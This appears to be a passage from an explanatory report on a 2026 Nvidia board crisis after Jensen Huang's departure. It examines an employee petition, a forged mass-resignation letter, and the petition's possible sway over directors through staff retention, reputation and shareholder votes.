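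The two boards had different financial worries. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued it at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk, so many of those who signed stood to lose a lot of money if he did not return. Nvidia had just reported record sales, but its shares trade every day, and by 20 November they had lost almost half of their October value. If Jones still owned the shares he had held in March, that fall cost him about $800 million on paper. Directors with stakes of that size would have known that investors were unhappy even without a petition.

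After OpenAI's staff won, most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. Nvidia's directors kept their seats.

### Did anyone at Nvidia threaten to resign?

A fake letter making that threat spread on X on Friday 13 November. It bore the names of several senior Nvidia executives, including one of the company's co-founders, and warned that they would resign together and move to Musk's company SpaceX unless Huang returned. In *"젠슨 황 복귀 안 하면 집단 사직"⋯엔비디아 임원 서한은 '가짜'*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, 김 (2026) explains that someone had copied the OpenAI staff's 2023 letter and replaced OpenAI with Nvidia, Altman with Huang, and Microsoft with Musk.

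There were real warnings, though on a much smaller scale. *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated* (Borja, 2026) reported an internal letter in which an employee told the board and top executives that "talent at Nvidia is now contemplating departing". The employee was describing what colleagues might do, which is weaker than a promise by named people to leave. The article appeared on 17 November, about an hour before the earnings call on which Jones ruled out Huang's return.

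At least one engineer left, or said he would. Darrel Dai, who worked on robotics research, announced his decision on X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit*. He admired Huang but also wanted to know exactly why Huang had resigned, which reinstating him would not have explained.

Some signatories may have privately threatened to resign. But there is no public evidence of an organised threat by real employees, and the best-known example was a forgery.

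### How a petition can still matter

A petition without legal force can still be a warning to directors that skilled staff may leave. Keeping those staff is part of the directors' job, and at Nvidia the board's compensation committee oversees it. If several thousand engineers sign a petition, some of them are probably also considering jobs elsewhere. The fall in the share price made this more pressing, because Nvidia pays its staff partly in shares that they receive over several years, and an engineer gives up less by leaving when those shares are worth half as much.

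However, employees could sign a web page without giving up the salary and any shares they had yet to receive, which they would lose by resigning. Many people who say they may leave a job stay in it. Dai's departure is a single case, and Huang's absence was too short to show whether others would have followed. The board also refused to reinstate him after thousands of self-described employees had signed, so the directors either doubted that many would leave or were prepared to take the risk.

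Reputation was another possible source of influence. Nolan reports that some investors feared Nvidia's investments in other companies and its support for the wider AI industry could weaken or collapse without Huang. That fear was harder to dismiss because well-known founders had signed the petition, and some of them ran the kind of company that Nvidia supports. Ruchica S writes that Musk's warning about handshake deals raised the same worry about suppliers.

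But a director who cared about being respected also had reason to refuse, because giving in could damage Nvidia's reputation. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, who called it "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought Huang had now learned that he could do anything he wanted. These critics were reacting mainly to Trump's intervention, but their objection applies equally to a board that changes its mind because of a petition.

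Signers who own shares could have the most influence at the next board election, but only if they voted. Nvidia warns that brokers may not vote their clients' shares in director elections without instructions, so a shareholder who signed the petition but did not vote would have no effect on the result.

The board can also ask the shareholders with the most votes what they think. In autumn 2025, Nvidia contacted its largest institutional shareholders, who together owned 34% of the company. The directors would learn much more about their chances of re-election from a few such conversations than from the website. Private calls from the big funds for Huang's return could have mattered a great deal, but there is no public record of any.

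Since 23 November, the next election has been more useful to the petition's opponents. Day has said that shareholders "should demand a new board". Critics can easily object to the directors' long service, because four of them first joined in the 1990s. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve no more than eight years because they stop being independent after that. Anyone who wants to nominate rival candidates has until 26 March 2027 to do so, and would probably have to win without Huang's 3.58%.
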